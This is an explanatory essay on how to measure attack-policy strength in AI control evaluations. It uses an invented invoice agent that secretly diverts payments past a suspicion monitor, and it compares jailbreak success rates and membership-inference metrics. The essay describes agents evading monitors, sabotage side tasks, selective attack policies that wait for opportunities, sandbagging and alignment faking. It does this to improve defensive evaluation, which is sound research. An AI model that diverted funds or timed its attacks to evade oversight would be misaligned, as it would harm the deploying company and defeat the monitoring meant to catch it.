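# Measuring the strength of attack policies in AI control evaluations

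## How a control evaluation produces its numbers

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI system to find out how often the system, if it tried, could do harm without getting caught. These tests matter most for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out work over many steps, such as reading files, running code or making payments, often with little human supervision. Agents need access to real systems to do this work, and they could use the same access to do damage. AI control is the field of research that builds these safeguards and measures how well they work.

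These safeguards supplement the training meant to make a model behave well, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as "a second line of defence". A company can filter a model's inputs and outputs, read its written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan, restrict what the agent can access, and have people check its work. Researchers call the whole set of safeguards around an agent the protocol. Many protocols include a monitor, often a second AI model, which reads a record of the agent's actions and scores how suspicious they look.

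*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors as imperfect and vulnerable to deliberate attack, so evaluators need to measure how often they fail. This requires an opponent, which the red team supplies. The red team cannot wait for a real AI saboteur, so it builds an imitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) outlines the method in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. The red team uses stand-in AI models and environments to simulate what would happen if a company deployed a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

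### Why the test assumes a hostile model

Control evaluations use a deliberately hostile agent because nobody has a dependable way to check whether the real agent is hostile. AISI concedes that it cannot currently guarantee that highly capable AI systems will act as humans intend. Developers test how their models behave, but as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, they cannot test a model in every situation it might meet, so they use a limited number of settings and have to ask how far the results apply elsewhere.

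A model may also notice that it is being tested. Casper and colleagues report that models can now often do this, and that it makes test results less trustworthy. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that a sufficiently clever model that hid its intentions might fool the company's assessment of them.

Behavioural tests still give some information about how models compare. OpenAI compared test results with behaviour in real use and found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But the rate of misbehaviour in a test may overstate or understate the rate in deployment. Models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect from a model trying to look good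 in tests.

A control evaluation assumes that the model is trying to cause harm, so it doesn't depend on measuring the model's motives. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) divide the risk from a misbehaving model into means, motive and opportunity. They write that motive is hard to measure, particularly because models sometimes fake being aligned. They list control evaluations as evidence about opportunity, meaning whether a model could get the chance to cause harm undetected given the safeguards in place. If an agent doing its best to cause harm rarely succeeds undetected, the company can tolerate much more uncertainty about what the agent actually wants. The evidence is meant to hold, in AISI's words, "even in case of intentional scheming".

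The argument works only if the red team's attack is about as good as anything the real model could come up with. Using the real model as the attacker does not fully solve this, because a hostile model could attack badly on purpose. Delaney and colleagues raise this worry, called sandbagging, about capability tests in general, and it seems to apply here just as well. The approach may also work only for a limited time. AISI does not expect control methods to scale reliably past a certain level of capability, and Delaney and colleagues think that evidence about motive will probably matter most in the long run.

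### An invented evaluation

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The agent's main task, the legitimate job the company gives it, is to match a batch of invoices to orders and schedule the correct payments. The red team chooses a side task, a harmful goal the agent will pursue while it does the main task. Here the side task is to send one payment to an account the attacker controls. Real evaluations have the same structure. For example, Anthropic uses a benchmark that pairs each main task with a harmful side task, and instructs the agent to complete both without raising a monitor's suspicion.

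The red team also needs an attack policy, the rule or model that determines when and how the agent misbehaves. It could be a standing instruction to attempt the side task every time, or a more selective policy that skips it most of the time. Suppose this red team uses the standing instruction.

The company first has the agent do only the main task in 1,000 honest runs. It then carries out 200 attack runs under the same protocol, with the agent following the attack policy. After each run, the monitor gives a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, for how likely the run is to be harmful, and flags the run if the score is above a threshold the company has chosen. A lower threshold can catch more attacks but can also flag more honest runs. A flagged run counts as caught, and the company holds back the run's payments until a person has looked at them. The evaluators separately check the payment records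 to establish which tasks the agent completed, because the suspicion score doesn't measure this.

| Runs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Attack runs, side task completed | 84 | 56 | 140 |
| Attack runs, side task not completed | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| All attack runs | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The agent completes the main task in 800 of the honest runs and 120 of the attack runs. Those 120 include 42 of the 56 attack runs in which the agent completed the side task and the monitor missed it.

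Evaluators use the honest runs to measure how much the protocol interferes with legitimate work. The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that the monitor flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. Usefulness is the share of honest runs under the protocol in which the agent completes the main task and the company releases the result. If the agent failed at the main task in all 10 flagged runs, the company releases all 800 completed batches and usefulness is 80%. If the agent completed the main task in all 10 and the company never released those batches, usefulness is 79%.

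The false positive rate is the share of honest runs that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. In this evaluation, 10 of the 118 alarms are false, or about 8%, but that share depends on the company's decision to carry out one attack run for every five honest ones. If real use had one attack run for every 10,000 honest runs, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for each attack run. Almost every alarm would then be false, even though the false positive rate would still be 1%.

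The monitor flags 108 of the 200 attack runs, a true positive rate of 54%. It misses the other 92, an evasion rate of 46%. This rate includes runs where the agent failed the side task. The agent completes the side task in 140 of the 200 runs, a side-task success rate of 70%.

Neither evasion nor side-task success alone is a good measure of an attack's strength. An attack policy that told the agent to behave perfectly would presumably evade this monitor about 99% of the time, as honest runs do, but it would pose no threat. An attack policy that had the agent steal money as blatantly as possible might have a very high side-task success rate and never get past the monitor. The company fears a run in which the theft goes through and nobody notices. The uncaught attack success rate is therefore the share of all attack runs that complete the side task without the monitor flagging them. Here it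 is 56 out of 200, or 28%. Anthropic reports the same kind of figure and calls it the stealth success rate. Safety is one minus the uncaught attack success rate, so this protocol scores 72% against this attack policy.

An evaluator might count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes the main task, because an agent that diverts a payment but leaves the invoices in a mess would attract attention even without a monitor. The attack policy does interfere with the main task, which the agent completes in 80% of honest runs but only 60% of attack runs. Under this stricter definition, 42 of the 200 runs, or 21%, count as successful attacks. Subtracting that from one, the evaluator would report 79% instead of 72% for the same runs and the same monitor.

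### Why evaluators have to count the joint rate directly

The table gives an uncaught success rate of 28%, or 56 uncaught successes. Multiplying the rate at which the agent completes the side task (70%) by the rate at which it evades the monitor (46%) overestimates this, giving about 32%, or about 64 uncaught successes.

Multiplying the two rates is only valid if completing the side task has no bearing on whether the monitor flags the run. In this example it does. The monitor misses 56 of the 140 runs in which the agent completed the side task, which is 40%, but it misses 36 of the 60 in which the agent did not, which is 60%. The correct calculation uses the miss rate among the successes:

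uncaught success rate = side-task success rate × share of successes not flagged = 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28

Successful attacks may be caught more often because a diverted payment leaves something in the record for the monitor to find, while an attempt that the agent gave up early may leave very little. The correlation could just as easily go the other way. If clumsy runs tended both to botch the transfer and to look suspicious, successful runs would look less suspicious than failed ones, and multiplying would give too low a figure. Multiplying does give too low a figure for the share of attack runs in which the agent succeeded uncaught and also completed the main task. Uncaught successes made up 28% of attack runs, and the agent completed the main task in 60% of all attack runs, which multiply to about 17%. The true share is 21%, because the agent completed the main task in 75% of the uncaught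 successes.

The two separate rates, 70% for success at the side task and 46% for going unflagged, leave a wide range of possible results. The agent failed at the side task in only 60 attack runs, so at least 32 of the 92 unflagged runs must be successes, and all 92 could be. The uncaught success rate could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 46%, which puts safety between 54% and 84%. An evaluator who publishes the two rates without the joint count leaves out the most important number, and readers can't calculate it from the rates alone.

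### What a safety figure describes

The 28% was measured on 200 particular runs. The company presumably cares more about the estimand, which is the population quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. Here the estimand might be the uncaught success rate that this attack policy would have over all the invoices the company handles under this protocol, or it might be the rate that the best attack policy available to the model would have. Another 10,000 runs with the same attack policy would give a quite precise estimate of the first rate but almost no information about the second, except that it is at least as high as the first.

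This matters most when the result looks reassuring. Suppose the company improves its protocol, carries out another 200 attack runs and finds only two uncaught successes, for a safety of 99%. If the agent completed the side task in 140 runs and the monitor flagged 138 of them, the monitor seems good. But if the agent completed the side task in only four runs and the monitor flagged two, the monitor missed half of the successful attacks, and safety was 99% mostly because the agent was bad at stealing.

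Those two cases are easy to tell apart with the full table. A harder case is an attack policy under which the agent completes the side task in all 200 runs, but so conspicuously that almost any monitor would flag 198 of them. The side-task success rate is then 100% and the true positive rate is 99%, but evaluators can't tell from these counts whether the monitor is good or the attack was crude. They would have to try a better attack to find out. The tests for whether an attack was too weak all need more information than the safety figure contains.

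Before a model is released, there are no real cases of harm for a monitor to catch, so developers evaluate their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are fabricated examples of an agent causing harm. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), AISI's red team found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the attack policy used to generate them.

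Those percentages are shares of successful attacks, so the matching figure in the invoice example is the 40% of successes that went unflagged, not the 28%. As a rough illustration of what they would mean for safety, suppose every attack policy completed its side task in 70% of runs, as the invented one did. The same monitor would then score 99.9% on safety if it missed 0.2% of the successes, and about 84% if it missed 23%. A company might well deploy an agent based on the first score but hesitate over the second.

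The 28% and the 72% in the invoice example each depend on both the attack policy and the protocol. The same attack might do far better or far worse against a different monitor, so neither number is meaningful without a description of both sides. Even with that description, a reader still has to judge whether the attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do, and AISI regards showing that they do as a difficult and unsolved problem.

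## Attack success rates: the case of jailbreak comparisons

The uncaught attack success rate resembles a metric used in research on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting an AI model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Jailbreak researchers report an attack success rate, usually the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked, and use it to rank attacks and to argue that one model is safer than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that these rates often cannot support such conclusions. Most of the problems they describe also apply to control evaluations, but retries work differently because a saboteur who gets caught usually can't try again.

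### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues start with an example from medicine. Suppose that 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared to 40% of those on the standard treatment. These percentages describe what happened in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients will do. For that purpose, the percentages are only estimates of the survival rates in a wider population, which are the estimands. If the trial had measured two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the standard one, the two percentages would be estimates of different things, and a larger trial would make them more precise but not comparable.

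An attack success rate is also an estimate, and studies often leave unclear what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues address this with a threat model, which defines what counts as a success, the population of harmful requests that the test should represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can change. The evaluator also needs a rule for combining several attempts at one request into a single result. Together, these choices determine the estimand, which is the probability α that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from the population.

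A control evaluator has to make the same choices. In the invoice example, these choices would include which invoices and thefts the test should represent, whether a theft counts if the agent botches the main task, what the red team knows about the monitor, and how many tries the agent gets.

Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that are jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that if we knew both estimands exactly, the difference between them would support the claim we want to make. The second is measurement validity, which means that the measured rates reflect those estimands without systematic error. Neither condition has much to do with sample size, so a comparison with narrow confidence intervals can still fail either one.

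Kaur (2026), writing from a security vendor's research lab, makes a similar point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The success rate an evaluator observes can change even when the model stays the same, because it also depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Kaur concludes only that evaluators should work out which claims the rate supports. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, its success or failure doesn't help an evaluator tell which kind of model they are testing. Likewise, an attack policy that did equally well against a good protocol and a bad one wouldn't help an evaluator tell the two protocols apart.

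### One response against 392

The main case in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues. They compared their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, with an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Meta's open model Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, and concluded that their method was more effective.

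Huang and colleagues sampled far more responses for their own method than for the rival one. The rival method adjusts each request over 500 steps, and they sampled a single response to the final version. For their own method, they sampled eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings of the model, or 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the attack succeeded on that request if the judge accepted the pick. (The judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, decides whether a response counts as a success.) Chouldechova and colleagues checked that picking with the scoring model instead of the judge lowers the success rate only modestly. So 0.89 is roughly the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while 0.31 is the share on which a single sampled response did.

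A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each response to a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One response fails with probability 1 − p, and K responses all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.01, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time. With 392 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^392, or about 0.02, so the chance of at least one success is about 0.98. Changing only the counting rule therefore raises the success rate of the same weak attack on the same request from 1% to about 98%.

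The figures 0.89 and 0.31 estimate different quantities, like two-year and three-year survival, so the gap between them can't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give the rival method 392 attempts at each request, by using 392 of the 500 versions of the request that it produces along the way.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and plugging in an average across requests can give very misleading results. For example, 100 requests might have an average success probability of 20%. If the attack always works on 20 of them and never on the other 80, 49 attempts per request still give a success rate of 20%. If it instead works 20% of the time on every request, 49 attempts give a success rate of almost 100%.

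Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this when they sampled 49 responses per request under each of Huang's 49 settings. On the 13B model, the single-response success rate stayed at around 0.2 under almost all of them. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. At higher temperatures, many requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when the attacker gets 49 tries. Most of the increase in vulnerability that Huang and colleagues attributed to certain settings seems to have come from combining random output with many attempts.

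Which of two attacks is stronger can also depend on how many attempts each gets. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One attack did worse with a single attempt per request but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on about 93% of requests, compared to 75% for the other attack.

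Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100 attempts per request. The obvious method, putting each request's observed success rate into the formula above and averaging the results, was off by 12 percentage points on average across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, and it never overestimated. One reason is that a request with no successes in its first 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. They instead fitted a smooth distribution of success probabilities across requests, which allows for small probabilities that may not produce a success in 100 attempts. This cut the average error to 1.7 points.

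Reporting success rates at several budgets is probably safest. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, after reversing one of their own rankings. Under the original settings, one attack beat another by 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five responses per request, the first attack lost by 16% to 66%. They also changed the structure of the losing attack's search and didn't repeat the full experiment, so the number of responses may explain only part of the reversal.

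### A baseline that only asks again

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, giving each jailbreak about 50 chances per request but the unmodified request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 chances too, sending each of the study's 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% (±4 points), and most of the others scored below 60% on Llama 2.

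This result is limited to one small model released in 2023, run at a temperature of 2.0, which makes its output very random. Chouldechova and colleagues also used a different judge than the original study did. They expect the two judges to agree on most responses, but say the 83% and 88% are not directly comparable.

The judge may matter more than they expected. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to the same model 100 times each, at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They then scored the responses in several ways:

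| How they decided that a response was a success | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|
| The response contains none of a list of refusal phrases | 100% |
| A trained classifier from Huang and colleagues | 80% |
| An AI model (Qwen3-30B) following a detailed scoring guide | 50% |
| An author's informal reading | about 42% |

Some of the responses that passed the cruder checks were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. The judge used for the 83% figure also came from Huang and colleagues, so that figure may well include many such responses, especially at a temperature of 2.0. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled a single response to each of the 50 unmodified requests, none succeeded under any of the three automated judges. Even an increase from zero to 42% is large, and it came entirely from repeating the requests.

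The baseline should get the same budget as the attack. In a control evaluation, this would mean comparing an elaborate attack policy with a plain instruction to do the side task, using the same number of runs for each.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose now that two studies do estimate comparable quantities. Their measured rates can still be wrong if the judge is wrong. Let α be the true success rate. The judge correctly counts some share of the real successes, which is the judge's true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly counts some share of the failures, which is its false positive rate (FPR). These are separate from a control monitor's rates of the same names. With one response per request, the attack success rate (ASR) that the evaluator should expect to record is

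E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct an example in which the attack has the same true success rate, α = 0.5, on two systems. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, yet the expected recorded rates are 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other. Those figures imply that the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures on the first system (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60), and 76% of real successes and 16% of failures on the second (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46). A reader would conclude that the second system is safer, when the only difference is in the kind of mistakes the judge makes. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, even if its overall accuracy is the same on both.

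Real judges seem to make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge recorded a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI judge scoring the same jailbreak recorded 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. If the two judges were applying the same definition of success, at least one of them must have ranked the models incorrectly.

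Errors can also depend on the attack. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight kinds of attack, and one ranked first, with an average success rate of 96%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. The same attack ranked last, at 2.7%, under the AI judge with the detailed scoring guide. When they looked at 50 of one model's responses to this attack, 31 restated the request in English without answering it.

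False positives inflate an attack's success rate much more when each request is attempted many times. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly marks 1% of failed responses as successes, independently each time. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39.5%, so an attack that never worked would seem to succeed on about two in five requests.

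In a control evaluation, the judge's job is to decide whether the agent completed the side task. For the invoice agent this is easy, because the evaluators can look up the payments. It's harder if the side task is to make a piece of research subtly wrong, and the evaluators may then have to rely on another AI model's opinion. Errors matter most when real successes are rare, which is exactly what a company hopes for from a good protocol. Suppose that the true uncaught success rate is 2%, and that the judge counts 90% of the real uncaught successes and 2% of all other runs. Then the expected recorded rate is

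0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.038

This judge classifies 98% of the runs correctly, but the success rate it records is nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the recorded successes are false positives. If the company improved the protocol enough to halve the true rate to 1%, the recorded rate would fall only to about 2.9%.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by solving the formula for α:

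α = (recorded rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the numbers above, this correction recovers the true 2%, but it is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated false positive rate. If the evaluator estimated that rate at 3% when it was really 2%, the corrected figure would be below 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that studies measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method, which jailbreak studies rarely do.

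Harmless requests can also make measurements invalid, even if the judge is accurate. Chu and colleagues reported their highest success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 80%, for requests about political activities, which they believed OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy and found that complying would clearly violate it for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Side tasks need the same scrutiny, because a high success rate on a side task is not much evidence of danger if completing it would do no real damage.

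### Why retries are worth less when capture ends the series

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article by Irregular, a company that tests the cyber capabilities of AI models, distinguishes attackers who can keep trying many targets from attackers for whom detection may permanently end the attack. An AI agent working inside a company is probably closer to the second kind, because the company can be expected to take the agent out of service if the monitor flags an attempted theft and a person confirms it.

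To see what this does to the arithmetic, let u be the chance that a single attempt is an uncaught success and c the chance that the monitor flags it. The remaining possibility, with probability 1 − u − c, is that the attempt fails without anyone noticing, and then the agent can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding before being caught is

u + (1 − u − c)u + (1 − u − c)²u + … = u / (u + c)

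The first term is the chance of success on the first attempt, the second is the chance of an unnoticed failure followed by a success, and so on. In the invoice example, u is 0.28 and c is 0.54, so the agent's chance of succeeding before being caught is 0.28/0.82, or about 34%. If being caught had no consequences, ten attempts would give the agent a 96% chance of at least one uncaught theft.

| Attempts allowed | Capture has no consequences | Capture ends the series |
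|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 28% |
| 2 | 48% | 33% |
| 3 | 63% | 34% |
| 10 | 96% | 34% |

Extra attempts barely help the agent if being caught ends the series, because 82% of attempts end in either an uncaught theft or a capture. An evaluator who used the rule from jailbreak research that counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts works would make this attack look far more dangerous than it is.

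The single-attempt rate can also mislead in the other direction. A more cautious attack policy might have u = 0.02 and c = 0.01. Its uncaught success rate is only 2%, so it would look 14 times weaker than the policy in the invoice example in a standard control evaluation. But given enough attempts, its chance of succeeding before being caught is 0.02/0.03, or 67%, which is about twice the other policy's chance. Its cumulative chance of success would be higher from the 24th attempt onward. An agent that handles invoices every day could easily get that many attempts, so a red team that compared the two policies on one run each would pick the wrong one.

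Everything so far assumes the attacker needs only one success. Some harmful goals might require many, such as draining an account through a long series of small thefts. The chance of m uncaught thefts before the first capture is (u/(u + c))^m. For the original policy and five thefts, that is about 0.5%. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a comparable rule for jailbreaks, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt on it succeeds. The success rate under this rule falls as the number of attempts grows, whereas the usual rate rises.

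These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which they may not be. If the agent has found a real blind spot in the monitor, one uncaught theft makes another more likely. If failed attempts leave traces, a later audit might find them. It's also optimistic to assume that a flag always ends the series. The invoice monitor flags 1% of honest runs, and a reviewer used to false alarms might approve a real theft. To estimate what happens over a long deployment, a red team would do better to simulate the whole series, including the human review, than to extrapolate from single runs.

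For attackers who can retry freely, Irregular proposes a companion measure, expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one of its cyber challenges, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, so an attacker could expect to pay about $224 per success. On a harder challenge, it succeeded in about 4% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular acknowledges that prices change quickly, that costs differ between attackers, and that success probability matters more than cost when a failed attempt prevents further attempts. For a control evaluation, it might be more useful to count captures per success instead of dollars. The invoice agent gets caught 108 times for every 56 uncaught thefts, or about 1.9 times per success.

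### What to divide by

Jailbreak studies usually divide successes by the number of requests, however many responses they sampled for each. Control evaluators can choose among several denominators, and the choice matters most when the attack policy is selective. Suppose the red team replaces the standing instruction in the invoice example with a policy that waits for good opportunities. In 200 attack runs, the agent attempts the side task 40 times and completes it 30 times, 24 of them without being caught.

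| Uncaught successes as a share of | Standing instruction | Selective policy |
|---|---|---|
| All attack runs | 56 of 200 (28%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Attempted attacks | 56 of 200 (28%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Completed side tasks | 56 of 140 (40%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Dividing by all attack runs gives the usual uncaught attack success rate. This is the right denominator for a company that wants to know how much undetected harm to expect per run if its agent followed the policy. By this measure the selective policy is less than half as strong as the standing instruction.

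Dividing by attempts gives the chance that an attack succeeds once the agent decides to attempt it. This rate is more relevant to a company whose worst case is a single theft, because a patient agent can wait for a good moment. But the attempts are not a random sample of runs, so the company can't infer from the 60% what would happen if the agent attacked every time. The evaluators also need a rule for what counts as an attempt. If the agent looks up the attacker's account number and then decides not to go ahead, counting that run as an attempt lowers the rate. Ideally, the evaluators would settle the rule before looking at the results.

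AISI's red team divided by completed side tasks, so its rate counts the monitor's failures only on attacks that would have done damage. This is useful for studying a monitor, because the monitor gets no credit for attacks that failed through the agent's incompetence. But an agent that almost never manages to steal anything could still produce the 80% figure, so it is the wrong number for judging overall risk.

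Readers again need the underlying counts to convert between these rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and that the accompanying code often left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A control evaluator could avoid this problem with fairly little effort by recording, for every run, whether the agent attempted the side task, whether it completed it, and whether the monitor flagged the run.

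## Suspicion scores and honest behaviour: the case of membership inference

Whether the monitor flags a run depends on both the attack and the threshold. If the invoice company sets its threshold at 62, a theft that scores 63 and a theft that scores 95 both count as caught, although a slightly higher threshold would have missed the first. Evaluators learn more if they compare the suspicion scores of attack runs with those of honest runs. An attack policy hides well if its runs score about the same as honest ones.

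Privacy researchers make a very similar comparison. In membership inference, an attacker guesses whether a record, such as a patient's scan, was in a model's training data. The attacker scores each record and guesses "member" if the score is above a threshold. Since 2021, many of these researchers have changed how they judge such scores, and most of their reasons also apply to control evaluations.

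### From honest scores to a threshold

Evaluators can start with the highest false positive rate that the company can handle. If the agent handles 10,000 batches of invoices a month and the staff have time to check about 100 honest ones, that rate is 1%. The evaluators then set the threshold at the eleventh-highest score among their 1,000 honest runs, say 62. The monitor flags only scores above the threshold, so it flags the top ten honest runs, provided that the tenth and eleventh scores differ. In the invoice example, 108 of the 200 attack runs score above the same threshold, so the true positive rate is 54%.

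The order of these steps matters because evaluators who chose the threshold after seeing the attack scores could pick whichever one made the protocol look best. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) criticises a similar habit in privacy research. Many studies tune the threshold on labelled data from the model under attack, which a real attacker usually wouldn't have. When Jebreel and colleagues set thresholds using other models instead, the false positive rate moved away from its target and the attacker's "member" guesses became less reliable, especially when members were rare.

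A company could have the same problem if it collected honest runs in a test environment and then used the monitor on real work. Evaluators can partly guard against this by checking the false positive rate on fresh honest runs from the real setting. Even then, the threshold is somewhat uncertain because it depends on a handful of high-scoring honest runs.

### ROC curves and the area under them

Each threshold gives one false positive rate and one true positive rate. Evaluators get the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by lowering the threshold step by step and plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A monitor that flags runs at random produces a diagonal line between those two points.

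The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack run scores above a randomly chosen honest run, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(attack score > honest score) + ½ · P(attack score = honest score)

In the invoice example, evaluators could calculate the AUC by comparing each of the 200 attack runs with each of the 1,000 honest runs, for a total of 200,000 pairs. An AUC of 1 means every attack run scores above every honest run, while 0.5 means the monitor ranks attack runs no higher than honest runs on average.

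The partial AUC is the area under part of the curve, such as where the false positive rate is between 0 and 1%. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average true positive rate within the range, which is easier to interpret. The evaluator has to choose the range, and when two curves cross, a different choice can change which one scores higher.

A low AUC can also mean that the agent rarely attacked. Under the selective policy from the previous section, the agent attempted the side task in 40 of 200 attack runs. Suppose that the monitor scores all 40 attempts above every honest run, and that the other 160 runs look exactly like honest ones. The AUC is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the monitor looks poor even though it would catch every attempt. Evaluators therefore need a separate curve for the runs with an attempt, and probably another for the runs in which the agent completed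 the side task. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, similarly recommends that if an attacker filters the records before guessing, the study should report what share of records remained and how the attacker chose them.

### Why privacy researchers stopped trusting averages

Until 2021, most studies of membership inference reported either the AUC or the balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that both measures obscure how much an attack threatens privacy. In their example, one attack is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, while another has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the first seriously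 breaches some people's privacy and the second is practically useless.

They found a real example in one of the simplest attacks, which uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a given record. Training pushes the loss down, so the attacker guesses that records with a low loss are members. On a standard image classifier, this attack had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident, the guesses were right only 48% of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate was 0%. It did better at recognising images that were not in the training data, correctly guessing "non-member" every time among the 1% with the highest losses, but this does not breach anyone's privacy.

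The AUC has a similar weakness because it averages over all false positive rates, including ones that no attacker would accept. For any attack that does better than chance, false positive rates above 50% contribute more than half of the area. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. False positive rates below 0.1% take up only a thousandth of the width of a linear axis, while on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

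When Carlini and colleagues rescored earlier attacks this way, the ranking changed a great deal. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, a common set of small images:

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | True positive rate at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Song and Mittal | 59.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
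| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues' own attack | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The attack with the lowest accuracy, by Long and colleagues, had the second-highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It makes confident guesses only about unusual images, so it could not do well on average. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, however, it ranked below the attack by Sablayrolles and colleagues. This change in ranking is a good reason to publish the whole ROC curve as well as one point on it. Carlini and colleagues also tried several variants of their own attack. The variants all had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.72, but their true positive rates at low false positive rates differed by orders of magnitude.

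Researchers still follow this practice in 2026, but they disagree about which false positive rate to use. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (Rita, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) and *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) both use 0.1%. Tramèr also co-wrote the 2021 paper. *LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the AUC and the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and *AudioTrace* (2026) uses 5%. The review of explanation-based attacks recommends 1%, plus 0.1% or lower where the sample is large enough.

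Sample size may explain some of this variation. *AudioTrace* has 645 recordings that were not in the training data, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to less than one recording, 1% to about six, and 5% to about 32. Even so, a true positive rate at 5% false positives can't be compared with one at 0.1%.

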